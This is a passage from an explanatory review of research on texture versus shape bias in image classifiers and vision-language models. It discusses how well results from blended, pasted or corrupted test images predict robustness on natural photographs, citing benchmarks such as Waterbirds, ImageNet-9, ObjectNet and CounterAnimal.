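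Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images from 20 categories and no conflict pictures. People recognise ten of the categories mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For the shape categories, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws its contours in white on black. For the texture categories, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People identified 99% of these shapes and 87% of these textures.

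The score uses the rank of the correct label in a network's full list of answers:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rank

If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + ½ + ¼)/3 ≈ 0.58. Kim and colleagues calculate it separately for shape and texture. The table compares the results with the same networks' shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias |
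|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 × 9 patches | 0.052 | 0.719 | 6.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.563 | 0.568 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and repainted images | 0.725 | 0.514 | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50, blended and distorted images | 0.853 | 0.678 | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.429 | 0.503 | 73.8% |
| CMT-B, convolutions with attention | 0.887 | 0.623 | 29.9% |

The BagNet, which can't detect features larger than a small patch, scores very low on shape in both tests. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a strong texture bias when the two cues conflict, but it is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture when each is tested alone. Training with blended and distorted images made the network much more sensitive to shape and somewhat more sensitive to texture, while its shape bias fell slightly. Strong adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias but lowered both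 sensitivities.

Convolutional networks that could combine information from a larger part of the image tended to be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. Kim and colleagues also stored the numbers inside ResNets with less and less precision, which gradually damages a network. ImageNet accuracy and both sensitivities fell, but the cue-conflict shape bias rose, which shows how misleading that ratio can be on its own.

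The new test has weaknesses too. It measures shape and texture on different categories, so the balance between the two scores depends on which categories the researchers chose. Four training methods meant to encourage the use of shape all significantly raised the preference for it on the chosen categories, but none did on categories that neither shape nor texture clearly identifies. Kim and colleagues treat the increases on the chosen categories as evidence that their test works because they match expectations, but those expectations could be wrong.

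They also applied this check to Burgert and colleagues' method, which did not show the expected shift towards shape. The two groups agree that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends less on texture than its 22% shape bias suggests, but they disagree on how to measure that dependence.

### What is left of the texture-bias claim?

The original observation still stands. Standard ImageNet networks give the texture answer on the cue-conflict pictures far more often than people do, and Kim and colleagues' figure for ResNet-50 almost exactly matches the one from 2018. Problems with the icons or with unreadable textures may have exaggerated the human score, but they can't explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points.

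The explanation for that gap is less certain. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that networks rely more on texture than on global shape to recognise objects. Burgert and colleagues' results don't clearly contradict this narrower claim, since the standard ResNet50's performance fell slightly more when texture was reduced than when global shape was disrupted, even though the filter left about half of the texture. Their experiment does contradict the broader idea that a network needs little besides surface patterns. The standard ResNet50 seems to rely heavily on medium-sized parts of objects and much less on the overall arrangement of those parts.

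Geirhos and colleagues themselves removed most of the texture bias in convolutional networks by changing the training images, and modern training makes the same architecture less dependent on both texture and local shape. The claim that these networks are texture-biased by nature was never well supported. A shape bias of 22% is best read as a result for one trained network on one set of pictures. It doesn't mean that texture accounts for 78% of the network's decisions about photographs, and it doesn't show whether a higher shape bias would make the network more robust on natural images.

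### Vision-language models

Vision-language models follow shape more often than the older networks. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the 1,200 true conflict pictures to models from 2023 and early 2024 and asked which of 16 listed categories best described each. The table gives some of the results. Accuracy here is the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

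| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The average shape bias was 61.6%, and it was 63.9% when the models described the pictures freely. Larger language models did not consistently have a higher shape bias. GPT-4V refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, which lowered its accuracy but not its shape bias, because the formula ignores answers that match neither cue.

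Much of the shift towards shape probably comes from the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into features for the language model. Many of these models use a version of CLIP as their encoder, and one common version has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. But a full model's shape bias can differ from its encoder's. Across 11 models, the difference ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher.

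The language part also seems to turn mixed evidence into a one-sided answer. In the three models that Gavrikov and colleagues could examine this way, nearly all the probability went to one cue. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases. A low probability for the texture therefore doesn't show that the encoder failed to encode it.

Rewording the question can bring back some of that information. When the researchers used another language model to search for effective prompts, InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. They searched for these prompts on the test pictures, so the range may not carry over to new ones. Asking for texture generally had more effect than asking for shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. Instructions also changed people's shape bias, which fell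 from 96% to about 70% in Geirhos and colleagues' control experiment.

Language can also affect a vision model during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested models on a new set of conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. It reports that standard vision models relied mostly on texture, while models trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the result depends on the test. Kim and colleagues found a clear shape preference in all three versions they examined with REFINED-BIAS, but no consistent result with the cue-conflict images.

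## Do findings from blended images hold for natural ones?

Some do, depending on what they claim. A blended image set can show that a network is capable of a certain behavior, such as ignoring a digit when a background texture also predicts the label. It is harder to show that networks behave this way on photographs, and harder still to show that the networks that score best on blends also score best on photographs.

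### What has to match

A result holds for natural images only if the cue in the blends also occurs in them, is about as strong there, and has a similar relation to the label. For example, a network may recognise cows less often when a researcher pastes them onto beaches instead of meadows. This matters in practice if real photographs of cows mostly show meadows. If the pasted beaches are more vivid than real ones, the effect may have the same direction in real photographs but a different size. The background would be little help to a network trained on photographs with as many cows on beaches as in meadows.

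One convincing experiment is enough to show that an effect exists, but researchers have to test many models on both blends and photographs to show that a score ranks models correctly. If every model lost 10 points on pasted backgrounds, the test would show that backgrounds matter but would not help anyone choose between models.

### Edited images and new photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared synthetic and natural tests by evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most of the conditions were synthetic, meaning the images had been edited with noise, blur, style transfer or adversarial perturbations. Seven were natural distribution shifts, which use unedited images from a different source. These include ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's collection process,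 and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in varied rooms and from varied angles.

More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so a high score on a new one may reflect general accuracy and not robustness. To separate them, the researchers defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from acc₁, based on a curve fitted to 78 standard models. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, and a second scores 90% and 76%. If β gives expected shifted accuracies of 70% for the first and 82% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −6 points, although the second model is more accurate on both sets.

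Robustness to edited images was a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. Among nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on far more data was the main thing that helped, but only slightly. The best such model lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, and another, trained on 300 million images, showed no benefit.

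Adversarial training did help in one natural setting. When Taori and colleagues tested models on the hardest of several similar video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, because neighbouring frames differ slightly from each other, as attacked images do from their originals. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s, by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

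Style transfer was the closest thing to a blend in the comparison, which did not include α-blends or pasted objects. The comparison doesn't show that blends are uninformative, but it means nobody should assume that a score on them predicts natural robustness.

### When the edit resembles the shift

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied that the gap between synthetic and natural robustness was less general than claimed. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and a set of Google Street View storefronts to be classified by type of business.

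The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50s trained with different kinds of altered images. One method, DeepAugment, distorts images by passing them through a damaged image-processing network. For the storefronts, the networks trained on pictures from North America.

| Training | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Storefronts, North America | Storefronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
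| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

All three methods helped on ImageNet-R, and combining AugMix with DeepAugment lowered the error rate to 53.2%. Every method that helped against artificial corruptions also helped on the naturally blurry photographs. None of the three helped much on French storefronts, and style transfer and DeepAugment made performance there worse. Changing textures during training seems to prepare a network for new textures but not for new styles of building.

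The images in ImageNet-R are natural in the sense that nobody edited them to test a classifier, but some are cartoons rather than photographs. Taori and colleagues also found large gains on ImageNet-R, where combining AugMix and DeepAugment improved effective robustness by 11.2 points. The two groups therefore disagree less about the measurements than about how to generalise from them. The blurry photographs are the better evidence for transfer, because the artificial and natural versions share a clear physical cause, lost detail.

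Synthetic corruptions may be a better guide to robustness on natural images if they are chosen more carefully. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six groups. Two corruptions tended to share a group if training a network on one also made it more robust to the other. Blurs formed one group, for instance, and changes in lighting another. The researchers then built test sets with three corruptions from each group, so that no type of corruption dominated.

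Robustness to these balanced selections had an average correlation of 0.75 with robustness on five natural test sets, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for two widely used sets of corrupted images. The balanced selections had the largest advantage on renditions and sketches. On ImageNetV2, the corrupted sets had higher correlations, 0.86 and 0.92, than the balanced selections, at 0.79.

Those figures are very different from the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues reported for ImageNetV2, perhaps partly because the studies used different measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss in accuracy because they considered their models comparably accurate on ordinary images. But the models ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a large network pretrained on far more data. If better networks lose less accuracy on every test set, the losses will be correlated even when all the networks have an effective robustness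 of zero. A correlation of 0.9 can then help predict which model will do well, without showing that training against the corruptions would improve a model's performance.

### Objects on borrowed backgrounds

Of all blended images, pasted composites, which show a photographed object on a different background, are the most like photographs. Both parts are real, neither is transparent, and backgrounds predict objects in everyday pictures.

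Waterbirds, one of the best-known sets, contains birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the training images mostly show each kind in its usual surroundings. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

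The same birds appeared on both backgrounds, so the quality of the cut-outs can't easily explain the difference. CLIP presumably learned to associate birds with backgrounds from real images. It strongly favoured "landbird" on land backgrounds but was about equally accurate for both kinds of bird on water.

ImageNet-9 has more varied objects. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. A program cut out each object and placed it on a background from another photograph. To make the backgrounds, the researchers covered the original object with repeated strips of its surroundings. They avoided programs that learn from other images how to fill gaps, because such a program might put an insect back on a flower after the researchers had removed it.

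In one version, each object's new background comes from another image of the same class, so a dog appears in front of a typical dog background. In a second version, the background comes from an image of a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of the background's class. The table gives the results for five networks trained on ImageNet.

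| Network | Original images | Same-class background | Random-class background | Loss from new background of the same class | Further loss from random class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 8.7 |
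| DPN-92 | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 11.4 | 7.8 |

Random backgrounds lowered these networks' accuracy by a further 6 to 14 points, which is good evidence that they use backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also found that networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, still classified 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background could make a network name the background's class instead of the object's. That figure is based on the worst background the researchers could find for each object, so it is a poor guide to how often photographs cause such errors.

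The first loss in the table is larger than the second for every network. It includes the effects of rough outlines, mismatched lighting, odd positions and the absence of the object's own surroundings. It also varies from 11 to 21 points, so a network's total score on composites depends heavily on how much pasting affects it. Comparing the two versions, rather than comparing composites directly with ordinary photographs, removes much of this problem.

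### Does a stranger background do more harm?

Composites let researchers gradually vary the mismatch between object and background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) places objects from 918 ImageNet classes on 1,137 backgrounds. It measures how closely each object is related to the background's original object by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use for the two classes. Classes with similar weights, such as two kinds of bird, count as close.

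All 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Their accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. The trend remained after adjusting for the object's size and position, the particular object and background, and, in a separate sample, abrupt edges around the object.

The controls make a simple pasting artefact unlikely, but they can't rule out every visual mismatch. A fish may be harder to recognise on a desk because fish rarely lie on desks, or because underwater lighting looks wrong there. The result also depends on how one measures the distance between object and background. When Bersch and colleagues used a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, or CLIP's similarity scores for class names, the curves had a different shape. On a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human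 surroundings, objects more distant from the background were easier to recognise.

The researchers also used these images to study how one vision transformer fails. This type of network divides a picture into patches and combines the evidence from them. In some errors, many patches supported the correct object but the final answer matched the background. The researchers tuned a rule that sometimes replaced the network's first choice with its second. On the same 75,000 composites used for tuning, the rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. This suggests that the network had often found the object, though it doesn't prove what caused the errors. How common this failure is in ordinary photographs remains to be tested.

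### Do composites rank models correctly?

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports the accuracy of the same models on ObjectNet's real photographs and on ImageNet-9, which allows a small test of whether findings from blended images hold for natural ones. The table compares ordinary classifiers with CLIP models of a similar architecture.

| Architecture | ObjectNet, ordinary | ObjectNet, CLIP | ImageNet-9, ordinary | ImageNet-9, CLIP |
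|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 32.3% | 42.9% | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 27.6% | 43.7% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 54.9% | 82.5% | 85.2% |

CLIP was 11 to 20 points better on ObjectNet but only 1 to 3 points better on ImageNet-9. ImageNet-9's composites cover only nine classes and change only the background, while ObjectNet also shows objects at unusual angles and in unusual positions, so CLIP's advantage may be mostly in things the composites don't test.

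The comparison covered ten classifiers, three CLIP models and seven others, and their rankings on ImageNet-9 and ObjectNet were moderately similar, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Among the seven ordinary classifiers, accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set gave exactly the same order as ObjectNet, while the rank correlation between ImageNet-9 and ObjectNet was only 0.61. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but for ordinary classifiers, the composites seem to add nothing to what standard ImageNet accuracy already predicts, much as Taori and colleagues found for other edited images.

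Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-SCORE*, pasted 614 objects onto 867 plain backgrounds to study the effects of size, position and rotation. They gave two reasons not to worry about artefacts: other researchers had successfully trained models on pasted images, and comparisons between models matter more than absolute scores. The first reason shows that models can learn from such images, but artefacts could still affect a model that has not been trained on them. The second would hold if pasting harmed all models equally, but in ImageNet-9 it did not.

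Zhang and colleagues tried to make the images more realistic by generating whole scenes, such as a bench in a swimming pool, instead of pasting objects. CLIP recognised 95.8% of the objects in their generated scenes with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet. To make the test hard, they kept only images that several models had misclassified and people had checked. Other CLIP models scored only about 20% on these images. Unusual backgrounds rarely caused errors before this selection, so the low final scores mostly reflect how the images were chosen.

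### Real animals in unusual places

CounterAnimal tests the same idea without pasting. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist, grouped by whether the background is common or uncommon for the animal. A polar bear on grass, for example, belongs to the uncommon group.

CLIP models do worse on the uncommon group, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a gap of more than 5 points for every CLIP model it examined. Results from composites go in the same direction. But the polar bears on grass are different animals from those in the common group, photographed at different times and from different distances, so the background may not be the cause of the gap.

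To check this, the paper isolated the animals from their backgrounds before classifying them. For two of the models, the gaps stayed at about 10 and 6 points. Isolating an animal is itself an edit that could cause errors, but it should have narrowed the gaps if the background were the main problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) goes further and attributes the errors on CounterAnimal mainly to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species.

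ObjectNet raises a similar question, because its photographs are often cluttered. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) tested six networks on the labelled object alone, cropped from each photograph using a hand-drawn box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the full photographs. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Even so, the networks remained far less accurate than on ImageNet. Cropping removes distracting surroundings but also makes the object larger in the picture, so the improvement is only a rough measure of how much the surroundings matter.

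Composite images like those in Waterbirds keep the bird the same and change only the background, but the pictures are artificial. CounterAnimal uses real photographs, but the animals in them vary along with the backgrounds. Together, the two datasets are strong evidence that vision models use backgrounds, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many errors backgrounds cause in everyday use.

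### Do the benchmarks agree?

Researchers also use composites to choose between training methods meant to stop a network from relying on misleading cues. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024), results for 22 methods often contradicted each other between tests. Each network was scored on the group of images where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

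In earlier published results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, which contains photographs of objects in various contexts. Kirichenko and colleagues had used this method on their stacked images. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, a different one came first on Waterbirds, so even the ranking on a single benchmark isn't very stable.

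They proposed three tests of a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, the benchmark should give different methods different scores, and it should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they compared an ordinary network with one trained to give more weight to rare groups:

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ordinary network) ]

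Both probabilities are for the worst group. K is high when the misleading cue is what makes the task hard, because reducing the network's reliance on the cue then helps a lot. K depends on how often the cue and the label occur together, how easy the cue is to learn, and how hard the label is to learn without it.

Waterbirds passed all three tests, with K = 1.32. The researchers replaced its backgrounds with city and country scenes and got the same K, so the result doesn't depend on water. A benchmark based on ImageNet-9 failed all three. Accuracy barely varied between its groups, and K was −0.01. These results make ImageNet-9 a poor way to choose between training methods, though they don't contradict the drop of 6 to 14 points that Xiao and colleagues measured.

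For NICO++, K was −0.47, far from the value for Waterbirds. A training method that does well on Waterbirds may therefore be solving a problem that hardly occurs in NICO++. Bell and colleagues advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark with the closest K. In six of eight cases, this worked better than choosing by the average over all benchmarks. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, choosing by the closest K raised accuracy for the worst region only from 58.7% to 59.3%.

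### Does shape bias predict natural robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that relying on shape would make networks more robust, since a picture's texture changes more easily than its shapes. The results on ImageNet-R partly support this. Training with style transfer, which greatly raises shape bias, lowered the error rate of a ResNet-50 from 63.9% to 58.5%. But a larger network, ResNet-152, had an error rate of 58.7% with ordinary training.

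Other results indicate that shape bias alone doesn't determine robustness. Style transfer slightly increased errors on French storefronts. Adversarial training more than tripled shape bias in experiments by Kim and colleagues, but it raised the error rate on ImageNet-R to 68.6% for the model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. That model also made many more errors on ordinary images, so the gap between its error rates on the two sets shrank. A different adversarially trained model, in the comparison by Taori and colleagues, improved on ImageNet-R by 5.7 points.

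The most striking gains in shape bias and robustness come from a training method modelled on human development. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began training with images altered to mimic a newborn's vision, which is blurry, weak in colour and insensitive to faint contrast. They then gradually improved the images to match the vision of a 25-year-old. To simulate poor contrast sensitivity, they removed the weaker frequency components from each image's Fourier transform.

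In one experiment, three versions of a ResNet-50 were trained on 1.5 million photographs. Shape bias rose from 34% with ordinary training to between 70% and 90%. The version with a shape bias of 70% was slightly more accurate on ordinary images, at 65.0% compared with 63.0%. A version with a shape bias of 83% lost about 4 points of accuracy. That kind of training roughly doubled accuracy on images with the most severe noise, blur or bad weather. Under the strongest PGD attack in the experiment, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%.

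These results show that shape bias and robustness can improve together, but not that one causes the other. The training images had blur and missing detail, which probably prepared the networks directly for damaged test images. In separate runs, contrast development had the largest effect on both shape bias and robustness, while blur alone raised shape bias only to 41%. One change to the training images may therefore have produced both improvements.

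The robustness tests also used artificial damage and attacks, so they don't show how well the networks would perform on ObjectNet's viewpoints or on storefronts in another country. The low correlations in the earlier comparison of 204 models are a good reason to test this separately.

Lu and colleagues found another problem with shape bias as a measure. They tested networks on generated scenes whose parts form a hidden shape, such as a cat made of buildings. A network trained with style transfer recognised the shape in only 14.3% of images, despite its high shape bias. Their own network recognised 36.2%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 8.7%. Among large vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 21.2% and GPT-4o 15.2%. Shape bias is unlikely to be a dependable guide to photographs if it doesn't predict the recognition of shapes in other artificial images.

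### Digits on photographs

Fusion images are much less like ordinary photographs than pasted composites are, because objects in photographs usually hide whatever is behind them. Two complete pictures overlap mainly in window reflections, double exposures and faint watermarks, so a network that learns to recognise what is behind a transparent digit would rarely need that skill.

Text written over pictures is common, and it can mislead a model. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP did significantly worse when images contained misleading text. This resembles the competition between digits and photographs in blended images. But such text is usually opaque, and its meaning can suggest one of the possible labels. In Fusion, the digit is unrelated to the object, and the network never has to choose between them.

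Image size also limits the comparison. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, while the 224 × 224 images common in ImageNet experiments have 49 times as many. Fur, feathers and small parts of objects mostly disappear at the smaller size, so a network trained on small images can't learn to use the lost details. Those details may affect how easily an attacker can fool a network on full-sized images.

The Fusion networks were also trained from scratch on ten classes. Experiments with ImageNet-9 suggest this could matter. A ResNet-50 trained on its nine broad classes lost 14.3 points of accuracy when backgrounds were randomized, compared with 6.0 for the same architecture trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tried more detailed classes and more images, but neither explained much of the difference. Without knowing the cause, one can't simply adjust a result from a small network to predict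 how a broadly trained one will perform.

None of this undermines the basic result that networks can differ in robustness when they perform different tasks on the same images. To find out whether this happens with unblended photographs, researchers could train two networks on the same collection of animal pictures, one to name the species and the other the habitat, and then attack both on the same test photographs. Species and habitat are correlated in nature, so the researchers would also need enough pictures of animals in unusual places to tell which of the two each network had learned.

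Even if those networks clearly differed in their robustness to attacks, the difference might not extend to changes in viewpoint, location or camera. To find out, the researchers would have to test both networks on photographs from a different source.
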